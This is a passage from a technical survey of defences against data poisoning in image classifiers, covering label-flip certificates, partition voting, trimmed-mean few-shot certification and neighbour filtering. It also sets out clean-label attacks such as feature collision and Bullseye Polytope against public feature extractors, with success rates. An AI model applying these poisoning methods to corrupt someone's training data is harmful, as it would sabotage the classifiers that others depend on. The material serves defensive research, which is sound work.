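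The main drawback is the amount of training required. The experiments used 10,000 networks for each digit task and 1,000 for each CIFAR task, all trained from random starting weights, some on only 25 or 30 examples. With frozen features, a small probe could replace each network. It would train almost instantly and should learn more from so few examples. The sampling certificate would still hold if the feature extractor were trained on separate, trustworthy data.

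### Training against flips without a certificate

Some defences try to make flipped labels less harmful without proving a limit on the harm. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) introduces FLORAL, which trains a support vector machine while repeatedly attacking its labels. This kind of support vector machine can draw a curved boundary between classes, and it gives each training example a weight that measures how strongly the example shapes that boundary. In each round, FLORAL flips the labels of a random selection of the examples with the largest weights, then takes one training step on the changed labels. This is meant to keep the boundary from depending too heavily on any few labels.

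Bal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, and applied FLORAL to the 768 features it produced for each film review. They flipped the labels that most influenced a similar model and measured accuracy on correctly labelled reviews at the end of training.

| Flipped training labels | FLORAL | Ordinary support vector machine | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
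| 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL beats RoBERTa by 9.2 points. Its simulated attacks during training add only about half a point of this gain, and an ordinary support vector machine on the same features achieves the rest.

Bal and colleagues also compared FLORAL with the smoothed classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues on handwritten 1s and 7s. With 10% of the labels flipped, FLORAL reached 97.8% and the best smoothed version 86.8%. Part of the gap is likely due to the inputs, because both methods used the 784 raw pixel values. A curved boundary helps more with raw pixels than with a trained network's features, where a flat boundary may already separate the digits.

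These accuracies can't be compared with certified ones because they measure how a classifier did against one attack on the whole data set, whereas certified accuracy covers every possible choice of flips against each test example. Bal and colleagues also tested FLORAL against three published attacks and found that it still did well, but they warn that its performance may vary against other attacks.

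## Guaranteeing predictions by voting, and how features enlarge the guarantee

Voting guarantees predictions by limiting each label's influence, whereas smoothing adds noise to all the labels. Levine and Feizi split the training set into separate parts, train one classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote on every new image, so a flipped label can change only one vote.

### One label, one vote

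The version for label flips has four steps:

1. Sort the training images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels.
2. Deal the images out in that order into $k$ parts, like cards, so that the parts are almost equal in size.
3. Train one classifier on the labels in each part. Every classifier may also use all the other images, but without their labels.
4. For a new image, predict the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, pick the class that comes first in a fixed list.

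The first two steps don't use the labels, so an attacker who flips a label can't move the image to another part. Training must also give the same result every time it runs on the same data. Levine and Feizi ensure this by fixing the order of the examples and the random seed for each part.

At worst, a flipped label moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If $n_c$ classifiers vote for the winning class $c$, the prediction therefore stays the same under any

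$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

label flips, where $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if class $c'$ comes before $c$ in the list and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 620 of 1,000 classifiers vote "dog", 200 vote "fish" and the rest vote for other classes. The lead is 420 votes. After 210 flips, each of the two classes could have 410 votes. If "dog" comes first in the list, it wins this tie and the certificate covers 210 flips. If "fish" comes first, the certificate covers 209.

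The proof assumes nothing about how each classifier works, so the classifiers can be deep networks. But even a unanimous vote of $k$ classifiers certifies at most $k/2$ flips. A large guarantee therefore requires many parts, which leaves few labels for each classifier.

### Why small parts need shared features

With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier gets 50 labels, about five per class. Networks trained from scratch on 50 images average 23.2% accuracy. Levine and Feizi instead use SimCLR to learn features once from all 50,000 images, without labels, and then fit a linear classifier to the labels in each part. This raises the average accuracy of a single classifier to 75.8%.

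The table compares the two approaches. The certified numbers are the attack sizes at which certified accuracy on the whole test set is 50%.

| Parts | One classifier, own features | Vote | Certified insertions or deletions | One classifier, shared features | Vote | Certified label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
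| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With shared features, going from 50 parts to 1,000 lowers accuracy by less than two points and raises the guarantee from 25 flips to 392. The smoothed classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which also used SimCLR features, reached 50% certified accuracy at 175 flips. Voting also works with more classes. On 43 classes of German traffic signs, Levine and Feizi used 400 parts, each with just over two labels per class. The vote was 95.8% accurate and certified half the test images against 176 flips.

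The guarantee against inserted or deleted images is far smaller because the classifiers can't share features learned from the training images. An inserted image would also enter the self-supervised training and could change the features behind all 1,000 votes. Each network must learn only from its own part of the training set, and the best guarantee on CIFAR-10 covers nine insertions or deletions. A flipped label counts as two such changes, but that accounts for little of the gap between 9 and 392.

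The gap is small on handwritten digits. Levine and Feizi split the training set into 3,000 parts of 20 images each, and certified half the test images against 509 insertions or deletions and half against 645 label flips. Shared features add less here because digits are simple enough for a network to learn something useful from 20 examples.

For Dogfish, a certificate against 90 flips needs a lead of 180 votes. Suppose the features separate dogs from fish perfectly, so any part with labels of both classes votes correctly. Three labels per part give 600 parts. About a quarter of these contain only one class and always vote for it. A new dog would get about 525 votes for "dog" and 75 for "fish", which certifies about 225 flips. Real features would certify fewer, but 225 is well above the 90 needed. With ten labels per part, there would be only 180 parts, and even a unanimous vote would certify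 just 90 flips.

Even one label per part can be enough if the unlabelled images already fall into clear groups. On handwritten 1s and 7s, a specialised version of Levine and Feizi's method was 95.5% accurate and certified every correct prediction against 5,952 flips, or 46% of the labels. This requires a lead of at least 11,904 votes from only 13,007 labels, so most parts must have held a single label. The method presumably separated the digits almost entirely by using the unlabelled images, and needed the labels only to identify each group.

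### Counting the flips that each part withstands

Levine and Feizi's certificate assumes that one flipped label can change a part's vote. That may be true of a part with 50 labels, but it is far too pessimistic for one with 5,000. With ten parts, this assumption limits the guarantee to five flips, however robust the classifiers are.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace this assumption with a calculation called EnsembleCert. For every part and every class, they compute how many flips it takes to change the part's vote to that class. They then find the set of vote changes that overturns the result with the fewest flips. Suppose seven of ten parts vote "dog", three vote "fish", and ties go to "dog". An attacker must change three "dog" votes to "fish". If the three least robust "dog" parts need 15, 20 and 25 flips, the attack takes 60 flips, so the certificate covers 59, whereas the simple certificate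 would cover two.

With more than two classes, the attacker has more options. Moving a vote from the winner to a rival narrows the gap between them by two. Moving a vote from the winner to a third class, or from a third class to the rival, narrows it by one but may take less effort. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that finding the combination that takes the least effort is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items of different weight and value. A computer can solve it in time that grows with the square of the number of parts.

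Their second method, ScaLabelCert, calculates how many flips each part withstands. It relies on a known result about neural networks with infinitely wide layers. Training such a network is equivalent to fitting a *kernel method*, which scores a new image $x$ by its similarity $Q(x_i, x)$ to each training image:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, Q(x_i, x),$$

with labels $y_i$ of $-1$ or $+1$. For a support vector machine, the weights $\alpha_i$ normally depend on the labels. An earlier exact method had to allow for this and could handle only a few hundred examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that the dependence disappears under strong regularisation. A support vector machine has a setting $C$ that caps each $\alpha_i$, and if

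$$C \cdot \max_i \sum_j |Q(x_i, x_j)| \le 1,$$

then every $\alpha_i$ equals $C$, whatever the labels are. The score is then a sum of labels with fixed weights, and flipping the most influential labels first gives the exact minimum, as it does for ridge regression with a fixed penalty. The method also works for kernel regression, where the weights never depend on the labels.

The connection with ridge regression is even closer in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where the "network" takes SimCLR features as input and has one linear hidden layer. Up to constants, its kernel is the dot product of two feature vectors, so kernel regression with it is ridge regression on frozen features. The strongly regularised support vector machine, which is simpler still, adds up the new image's similarities to the training images of each class and picks the class with the highest total. If the classes are equally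 large, this amounts to comparing the image with each class's average features.

### Many parts or few

With kernel regression and a strong penalty ($\lambda = 100$), EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips on CIFAR-10 with ten parts and 173 with 1,000 parts. On handwritten digits with $\lambda = 0.1$, the median was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. With a weak penalty, adding parts enlarged the guarantee at first. The support vector machine's median on CIFAR-10 hardly changed until the parts became so small that one flip could change a vote.

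Splitting the training data can weaken a guarantee. Suppose 225 training images of dogs have identical features, and a classifier predicts "dog" for a similar image as long as most of the dogs it was trained on are labeled "dog". An attacker must flip 113 labels to change the prediction of a single classifier trained on all the images. If the images are split into 15 parts of 15, and a classifier trained on each part gets one vote, the attacker needs only eight flips in each of eight parts, or 64 in total.

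Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore also tested single classifiers trained on all the labels. On 1s and 7s, a single kernel regression still had a certified accuracy of almost 80% at the attack size where the best ensemble's had dropped to zero. On CIFAR-10, the single support vector machine kept a non-trivial certified accuracy with up to 1,000 labels flipped, or 2% of the total. Levine and Feizi certified nothing beyond 500 flips, which is the limit for any method that counts only votes from 1,000 parts.

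The two papers define the median differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Levine and Feizi report the number of flips at which certified accuracy over all test images is 50%. Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the median over correctly classified images only. For a classifier that is right on 80% of images, their median is the point where certified accuracy has fallen to 40%. This measure is more lenient, yet their median of 219 flips is still lower than Levine and Feizi's 392. Both groups used the same SimCLR networks, so the difference probably comes from the classifiers on top. The finding that ten parts beat 1,000 holds for strongly regularised kernel regression, but may not hold for Levine and Feizi's linear classifiers.

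The new certificates have other limits:

- They are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The output of a real network differs from that of the kernel method by an amount that shrinks roughly as $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the width of its narrowest layer. This doesn't matter to someone who fits a ridge regression to frozen features, because the calculation then applies to the classifier itself.
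- The support vector machine needs very strong regularisation, which can lower accuracy on clean labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues accept that their setting may not be the best for clean accuracy, but report that the results remain competitive.
- They did not test a single kernel regression on CIFAR-10, because the table of similarities between all pairs of 50,000 images was too large. With a dot-product kernel, the ridge formula avoids this table and needs only a matrix with one row and column per feature.

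For networks of ordinary width, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds how far poisoned examples can push the weights during training. It can certify a single network fine-tuned on the suspect labels, without a vote. The researchers fine-tuned a two-class network to detect drusen, a type of deposit, in retinal scans. If the attacker could change only labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original pretrained network until about 600 labels were wrong, or 20% of the drusen images in each training batch. The guarantee weakened faster when the attacker could also change images. Bounds of this kind can be very loose. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that an earlier version gave much lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than their own certificate.

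### Features from outside the target data

Images that an attacker inserts can't affect an extractor trained on other data, so the classifiers can share its features even when the attacker may change both images and labels. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) tested how much this helps in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*. Their extractor was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions.

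Liu and colleagues used *bagging*, which takes a vote among classifiers trained on small random samples, as Rose and Oprea's method does. They trained 1,000 classifiers per test and compared three kinds: a linear classifier on pixels, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and a linear probe on CLIP features. They also tried a vote among nearest neighbours in CLIP's feature space. Their main data set, STL10, has 5,000 training images in ten classes.

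| Method | STL10 accuracy | STL10 certified size | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, linear classifier on pixels | 35.2% | 3.7 | 35.8% | 21.2 |
| Bagging, network from scratch | 55.9% | 5.0 | 56.6% | 20.7 |
| Bagging, probe on CLIP features | 97.9% | 70.3 | 90.7% | 359.0 |
| Nearest neighbours, CLIP features | 96.3% | 138.7 | 86.5% | 929.4 |

The certified size is the number of training examples that an attacker may add, delete or alter without changing a prediction, averaged over correctly classified test images. (For bagging on STL10, the paper's introduction gives 1.3, 2.8 and 68.8 instead of 3.7, 5.0 and 70.3. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion.)

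CLIP features also prevented most of the accuracy loss caused by the defence. On STL10, the network trained from scratch reached 75.5% without bagging and lost almost 20 points with it, while the CLIP probe lost 0.6 points. Good features matter most when examples are few, and each classifier in the ensemble trains on a small sample.

The CIFAR-10 result suggests that most of the earlier gap between label flips and inserted images comes from the features. Levine and Feizi could certify half the test images against nine insertions or deletions, whereas bagging on CLIP features certified predictions against an average of 359 changed examples. The first figure is a median over all images and the second is an average over correctly classified ones, but this can hardly explain such a large difference.

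Nearest neighbours had larger certified sizes than bagging because a changed example can replace only one neighbour, while in bagging it may appear in many of the samples. The average certified size can be misleading because it leaves out the images that a method gets wrong. Nearest neighbours on raw STL10 pixels had a certified size of 36.6, seven times that of bagging with networks trained from scratch, but an accuracy of only 19.4%.

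Fine-tuning CLIP for each of the 1,000 classifiers raised accuracy only from 97.9% to 98.2% and the certified size only from 70.3 to 71.0. Training took 13 times as long, and the networks needed 338 gigabytes of storage instead of about 22 megabytes.

CLIP learns from captions, so the comparison shows the value of a very large amount of loosely labelled outside data, not of features learned without any labels. Liu and colleagues assume that the extractor is clean. Their certified sizes cover only changes to the target data, whereas a tampered extractor would affect every vote at once.

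### A handful of examples per class

Splitting five or ten examples per class into parts leaves almost nothing to train on. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, avoid the split and apply a classical idea from statistics, the trimmed mean, to distances between features. To classify a new image, FCert works as follows:

1. Measure the distance from the new image's features to those of each training example in a class.
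2. Sort these $K$ distances, drop the $K'$ smallest and the $K'$ largest, and average the rest.
3. Do this for every class and predict the class with the smallest average.

The default is to drop as many distances as possible, which leaves only the middle one or two.

For a class with sorted distances $d_1 \le \dots \le d_K$, an attacker who controls $T \le K'$ of its examples can raise the average most by replacing the $T$ closest examples with very distant ones. The average then can't exceed

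$$\frac{1}{K - 2K'} \sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i .$$

The lowest possible average has the same form, with $T$ subtracted in the limits of the sum instead of added. The prediction is safe if the predicted class's highest possible average is below every other class's lowest possible average.

Suppose a new image has distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the training images of dogs, and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 to those of fish. FCert compares the middle values, 3 and 8, and predicts "dog". If an attacker replaces two examples in each class, the middle value for dogs can rise no higher than 5 and the one for fish can fall no lower than 6, so the prediction stays the same. If the attacker replaces three dog images, the middle value for dogs could be anything. Wang and colleagues prove that no larger certificate is possible for this classifier, because some attack with one more poisoned example changes the prediction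 or produces a tie.

The FCert experiments used CLIP and DINOv2 for images, and text features from Google and OpenAI for newsgroup posts. Without poisoning, FCert was about as accurate as a linear probe or nearest class mean. Its certified accuracy, which holds against every attack of a given size, was higher than the accuracy of those two classifiers under one specific attack.

Reviewers of the paper raised doubts about how common this threat is. Anyone can check ten images by eye, but that doesn't help against clean-label poisoning. FCert covers clean-label poisoning too, because it lets the attacker alter the examples in any way, but it assumes that each class still has the same number of examples after the attack.

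CLIP can also compare an image with a caption, such as "a photo of a dog". *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds this comparison to FCert to make LeFCert. An attacker who poisons the training examples can't change the captions. The table shows results for five classes with ten examples each, all with CLIP features. The partition-voting row uses Levine and Feizi's method. CIFAR-FS consists of small photographs of objects and animals.

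| Method | CIFAR-FS, no poisoning | CIFAR-FS, certified at 3 | Bird species, no poisoning | Bird species, certified at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 80% | 48% | 86% | 46% |
| Partition voting | 88% | 60% | 94% | 66% |
| FCert | 88% | 72% | 96% | 66% |
| LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 96% | 84% |

Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so differences of a few points mean little. FCert's lead over partition voting is uncertain, and the two tie on birds, but LeFCert's advantage is clearer. All four methods drop to zero at five poisoned examples, because an attacker can put all five in one class and control half of its examples.

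The comparison lacks an important baseline, a classifier that uses only the captions. It would need no training examples, so no amount of poisoning could affect it. Without its accuracy, we can't tell how much of LeFCert's robustness comes from trimming and how much from the captions. LeFCert also works on networks of scientific papers linked by citations. On one of these, CiteSeer, it certified 49% of predictions against three poisoned examples, compared with 19% for FCert.

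Lai and colleagues also address a weakness of ordinary certified accuracy, which lets the attacker choose a different attack for each test image. To compute their collective certificate, they consider every way of dividing the poisoned examples among the classes, count how many test images could fail under each, and report the worst case. With four poisoned examples, this more precise analysis raised the certified accuracy of the same LeFCert classifier from 71% to 85% on a subset of ImageNet.

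If the attacker can make only tiny changes to the images, certificates can cover attacks on more than half the examples in a class. Lai and colleagues add noise to each image, remove it with a second network and average the features over many such copies. On the ImageNet subset, this method certified 48% of test images against seven slightly altered examples. But the method took about an hour to process 50 test images, compared with five seconds for plain LeFCert.

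Wang and colleagues tested FCert with at most 15 examples per class, but the method allows more. With 900 images per class, as in Dogfish, it would compare the test image's median distance to the dogs with its median distance to the fish. Flipping a label moves an image from one class to the other, which shifts each median by about half a place in the sorted list of distances. After the worst 90 flips, the median distance to the dogs would be at most about the 495th smallest original distance, and the median distance to the fish would be at least about the 405th. A "dog" prediction is therefore safe from 90 flips if the 495th smallest distance to a dog is less than the 405th smallest distance to a fish.

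Good features should meet this condition for most images. The rule has no penalty to tune and no weights to fit, so flipped labels can't affect its predictions in any other way. But it treats all features as equally important, which may make it less accurate than a linear probe. The user can compare their accuracy on a few hundred hand-checked images before choosing one.

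## Poisoned examples that exploit a known feature extractor

Voting certifies far more changes when the classifiers share features learned on outside data, but attackers can exploit a public extractor. Anyone can download the network and compute an image's features before the image enters the training set, so an attacker can look for a picture that people recognise as a dog but whose features lie among those of the fish. The label "dog" is correct, but a probe receives only the features, so the picture affects its training as a mislabelled fish would.

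### One image against one prediction

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues introduced this attack, called *feature collision*, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker picks a *target*, a test image to be misclassified, such as a particular photograph of a fish. A picture of a dog, slightly altered so that it has almost the same features as the target, then enters the training set. A probe trained to classify this picture as a dog usually classifies the target as a dog too. The attacker has to know the extractor but not the rest of the training data, and does not alter the target.

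On Dogfish, with a frozen ImageNet network, Shafahi and colleagues used each of the 1,099 test images as the target in turn. Adding one poisoned image to the training set caused the target to be misclassified every time, whereas an earlier method by Koh and Liang succeeded 57% of the time. The probe assigned the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Overall test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, so a user would not notice the attack by measuring accuracy.

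The probe in this experiment had more weights than training examples and fitted every label. A small example shows why that matters. Suppose each photograph has two features of size 1, one shared with the rest of its class and one unique to it, such as an unusual background. Ridge regression is trained on ten dogs labeled $+1$ and ten fish labeled $-1$, and it predicts "dog" when the score is positive. With $\lambda = 1$, a new dog scores $10/12$.

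Now an attacker alters one fish so that its features, including the background, exactly match the new dog's. The shared feature still favours "dog", because ten real dogs outnumber one altered fish. But the altered fish is the only training image with that background, so ridge regression gives the background a large negative weight. The new dog's score falls to $-2/13$, and the prediction changes to "fish". With $\lambda = 9$, the background's weight stays small, the score after the same attack is $2/7$, and the attacker needs four altered fish to change the prediction. The penalty that protects a probe from random label errors should therefore make collisions harder too.

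Fine-tuning also resists a single altered image. Shafahi and colleagues found that the network adjusts its early layers until the altered image is back among its own class, while the target stays where it was. With 50 altered images made from different photographs, attacks meant to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded about 60% of the time on a small CIFAR-10 network. When the targets were aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 53% of the time on randomly chosen images and 70% of the time on those the network classified with the least confidence.

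### Surrounding the target

Two images with nearly the same features in one network may be far apart in another, as *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out. Its attack, Convex Polytope, uses several altered images whose features surround the target's. A linear classifier can't separate a point from a group that surrounds it. If the target's features are a weighted average of the group's, so that $h(t) = \sum_j c_j\, h(x_j)$ with weights $c_j \ge 0$ that add up to 1, then

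$$w \cdot h(t) + b = \sum_j c_j \big(w \cdot h(x_j) + b\big).$$

If every altered image scores above zero, the target does too.

The target may still lie near the edge of the group, and may fall outside it in a slightly different network. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) puts the target at the centre instead. When the victim fine-tunes the whole network, the attack's reported success rate is 26.75% higher than that of the best earlier attack. Using several photographs of the same object as targets raised success on new photographs of that object by over 16%.

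The early success rates are hard to compare because each group chose its own conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated the original experiments and got success rates of 92% for feature collision and 88% for Convex Polytope. These rates fell to 51% and 19% when they used a more common training method and randomly cropped and flipped the training images. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the target image was mirrored. Some of the altered images were also so distorted that nobody would have accepted their labels.

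They then tested all the attacks under the same rules. On CIFAR-10, the victim uses a frozen extractor trained on other data and fits a probe to 2,500 images. The attacker has altered 25 of those images, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and half of those classes were used to train the extractor. An attack counts as successful only if the victim's probe assigns the target to the class the attacker chose.

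| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unknown extractor | TinyImageNet, known extractor | TinyImageNet, unknown extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

The Bullseye Polytope attack was about ten times as successful when the attacker knew the extractor. Against networks trained from scratch, it succeeded only 2.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 44% of the time on TinyImageNet. Keeping the extractor secret therefore helps, but an attacker can guess from the few popular ones or design the altered images to work on several networks at once.

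Average success rates also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored each test image by how often a network trained on clean data classified it correctly over the course of training, averaged over many training runs. With a frozen extractor, both feature collision and Bullseye Polytope succeeded much less often on images with high scores. Another attack, tested on networks trained from scratch, had a success rate of 47% on the 50 highest-scoring aeroplane images and 94% on the 50 lowest-scoring ones.

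The network's confidence at the end of training did not predict which images were vulnerable. In one comparison, average confidence was above 99.8% both for images on which the attack succeeded 47% of the time and for images on which it succeeded 91% of the time. A probe trains in seconds, so a user could retrain it many times and check by hand the test images whose predictions vary. But the measure needs clean training data, so a user who doubts the data would have to compute it on a hand-checked subset. It also failed on TinyImageNet, where some of the lowest-scoring images were the hardest to attack.

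Both evaluations used small convolutional networks. The figures may not hold for DINOv3 or CLIP, whose larger inputs give an attacker more pixels to alter.

### Attacks on overall accuracy

Some attackers want the classifier to make as many mistakes as possible instead of one chosen mistake. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on probes for CIFAR-10 in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. The attacker knows the extractor and all the training data, and adds 1,500 images (3%) made by altering clean photographs and keeping their labels. The table shows the probe's loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with two extractors trained on other data. The ResNet-50 learned its features from ImageNet without labels.

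| What the attacker adds | ResNet-50, 93.0% when clean | Vision transformer, 98.9% when clean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful features, inserted directly | 43.0 | 46.5 |
| Any images at all | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Images close to real photographs | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Images matched to harmful features, with abnormal ones removed | 7.2 | 6.3 |

The first row shows that some sets of features would ruin the probe, but it isn't a realistic attack because people submit images, not features. The difficulty for the attacker is finding natural-looking images with those features. Without restrictions, the attack on the ResNet-50 produced meaningless noise with values up to about 290 times the normal range, which a simple check would catch. The last row comes from a method that first works out harmful features and then looks for images that match them. The ResNet-50 probe lost 21.5 points under this attack before Lu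 and colleagues removed the 12% of added images with abnormal pixel values.

They conclude that transferring features to a new data set is more vulnerable than using features learned on the same images. When a smaller network had learned from the CIFAR-10 images, the matched images lowered its probe's accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.2 in the table. This difference is small and the networks differ, so the evidence for the conclusion comes mostly from images that a basic filter removes.

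Freezing the features greatly reduced the damage from an attacker who slightly alters every training image so that networks learn the alterations instead of the objects. Accuracy fell by 76 points for a network trained from scratch, 29 points for a fine-tuned one and 8 points for a probe on frozen features. So a frozen public extractor can protect overall accuracy while making a single prediction easy to attack.

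### Why some data sets resist

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, looked for the reason that the same attacks ruin some linear classifiers and barely affect others. They use three quantities, all measured along the direction $w$ of the classifier trained on clean data:

- *Separability* is the distance between the class averages, $\mathrm{Sep} = |\mathbb{E}_{-}[w \cdot x] - \mathbb{E}_{+}[w \cdot x]|$.
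- *Spread*, $\mathrm{SD}$, is the standard deviation of $w \cdot x$ within the classes.
- *Constraint size* is the width of the set $\mathcal{C}$ of points that the attacker may add, $\mathrm{Size} = \max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} w \cdot x - \min_{x \in \mathcal{C}} w \cdot x$.

A large $\mathrm{Sep}/\mathrm{SD}$ means the classes are compact and far apart. A large $\mathrm{Sep}/\mathrm{Size}$ means no permitted point lies very far out relative to the gap between the classes, which limits the influence of each added point. The table gives results for a linear support vector machine after the best of several published attacks, which added 3% to the training set.

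| Data set | Error before | Added error | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam filtering) | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The error before the attack poorly predicts the damage, as the Adult dataset shows. The classes in Dogfish are almost as compact and well separated as the 1s and 7s, but the permitted points span about 20 times the gap between the classes, compared with about four times for the digits. Limiting the feature values of training images therefore looks like the most promising protection for Dogfish.

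Suya and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage. If $L$ is the classifier's average loss on clean data, the attacker adds a fraction $\varepsilon$, and $\ell$ is the loss as a function of how far a point lies on the wrong side of the boundary, then no attack can push the error rate above

$$L + \varepsilon\, \ell(\mathrm{Size}).$$

For the support vector machine's loss, $\ell(\mathrm{Size}) = 1 + \mathrm{Size}$. With $L = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and a constraint size of 4, the error can't exceed 20%. With a constraint size of 40, the limit is 128%, which guarantees nothing.

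Filtering out extreme points on Enron raised $\mathrm{Sep}/\mathrm{Size}$ from 0.01 to 0.11 but left $\mathrm{Sep}/\mathrm{SD}$ at 1.18. The filter reduced the error after an attack only slightly, from 34.8% to 28.8%, probably because the classes still overlapped.

Better features can improve both ratios. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from a small network and from a ResNet-18 saved at several stages of its training. The attacker could add only points whose feature values lay within the range of the clean data. As the extractor improved, both ratios rose and the attack added less error. The correlation between the added error and each ratio was −0.98. The results were similar when the extractor had been trained without images of trucks or ships.

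This early evidence comes from one pair of classes and a handful of related networks, and it shows only a correlation. Lu and colleagues' results support that correlation less clearly, since the more accurate vision transformer lost nearly as many points of accuracy as the ResNet-50. The transformer still made about half as many errors after the attack (7.4% against 14.2%).

These measures describe overall accuracy and are a poor guide to single predictions. On Dogfish, adding 54 images raised the error by 7.9 points, while adding one was enough to change any chosen prediction. For single predictions, Suya and colleagues point to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture*, which holds that, with $N$ training examples, the number of poisoned ones that can be tolerated is proportional to $N/n$, where $n$ is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs to classify the target correctly. If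 better features reduce $n$ from 100 to 10, the tolerable number rises tenfold. An ordinary probe on Dogfish tolerates far fewer poisoned examples than the conjecture allows, so the user also needs a defence that takes advantage of the features.

### Filtering by neighbours

Feature collision can be detected because the altered dog image has features close to those of fish images. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, use this to filter the training set. For each training image, they find the $k$ images with the closest features and discard the image if its label is not the most common among them. $k$ should be more than twice the number of altered images so that they cannot outnumber the real ones in this comparison.

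| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Altered images removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Convex Polytope | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |

A simpler filter, which discards the images farthest from their class average, caught almost all the Convex Polytope images but only about half the collisions. An adversarially trained extractor with no filter stopped 98.6% of the Convex Polytope attacks but lowered test accuracy from about 94% to 85%.

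Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ of one to two times the number of images per class. That range suits a dataset with ten classes but not Dogfish, where twice the class size covers the whole training set. If an attacker can alter at most 54 images, a $k$ of about 110 would be enough there. When the target's class is much smaller than the others, its images can be outvoted, so the researchers first copy images from small classes until all classes are the same size. The filter then worked almost perfectly at every level of imbalance they tried.

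In these tests the attackers did not know about the filter. Peri and colleagues warn that it may fail if the altered images don't cluster as these did, and they call for attacks designed to get past it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang had already beaten several other filters with attacks designed to evade them. A neighbour filter takes little computation and is worth running, but it isn't guaranteed to stop an attacker who expects it.

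### Do label certificates cover altered images?

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that their certificate against label flips also covers clean-label attacks, but the proof holds the training features fixed, and altering an image changes them. The earlier counterexample relied on extreme feature values, but the certificate also fails in the example with backgrounds, where every image's feature vector has the same length. There, the prediction for the new dog survives any four label flips whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 9, but altering one fish image changes it when $\lambda = 1$, and altering four changes it when $\lambda = 9$. Altered images can do more damage because their features can be moved right next to the target's, while a label flip leaves the features where they were. The exact certificates of Mohgaonkar and colleagues also hold the inputs fixed, so they don't cover altered images either.

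Voting gives guarantees against clean-label attacks, but the user needs the version for inserted and deleted examples, which counts an altered image as two changes. The version for label flips assigns images to parts in order of their pixel values, so altering one image can move others into different parts. Bagging counts an alteration as one change. Either way, any shared features must come from outside data.

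If the attacker can make only small changes to each image, a certificate can use that limit. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) cleans the training images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. This defence reduced the success rates of seven clean-label attacks to 0–16%, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Rose and Oprea's framework can use the same limit.

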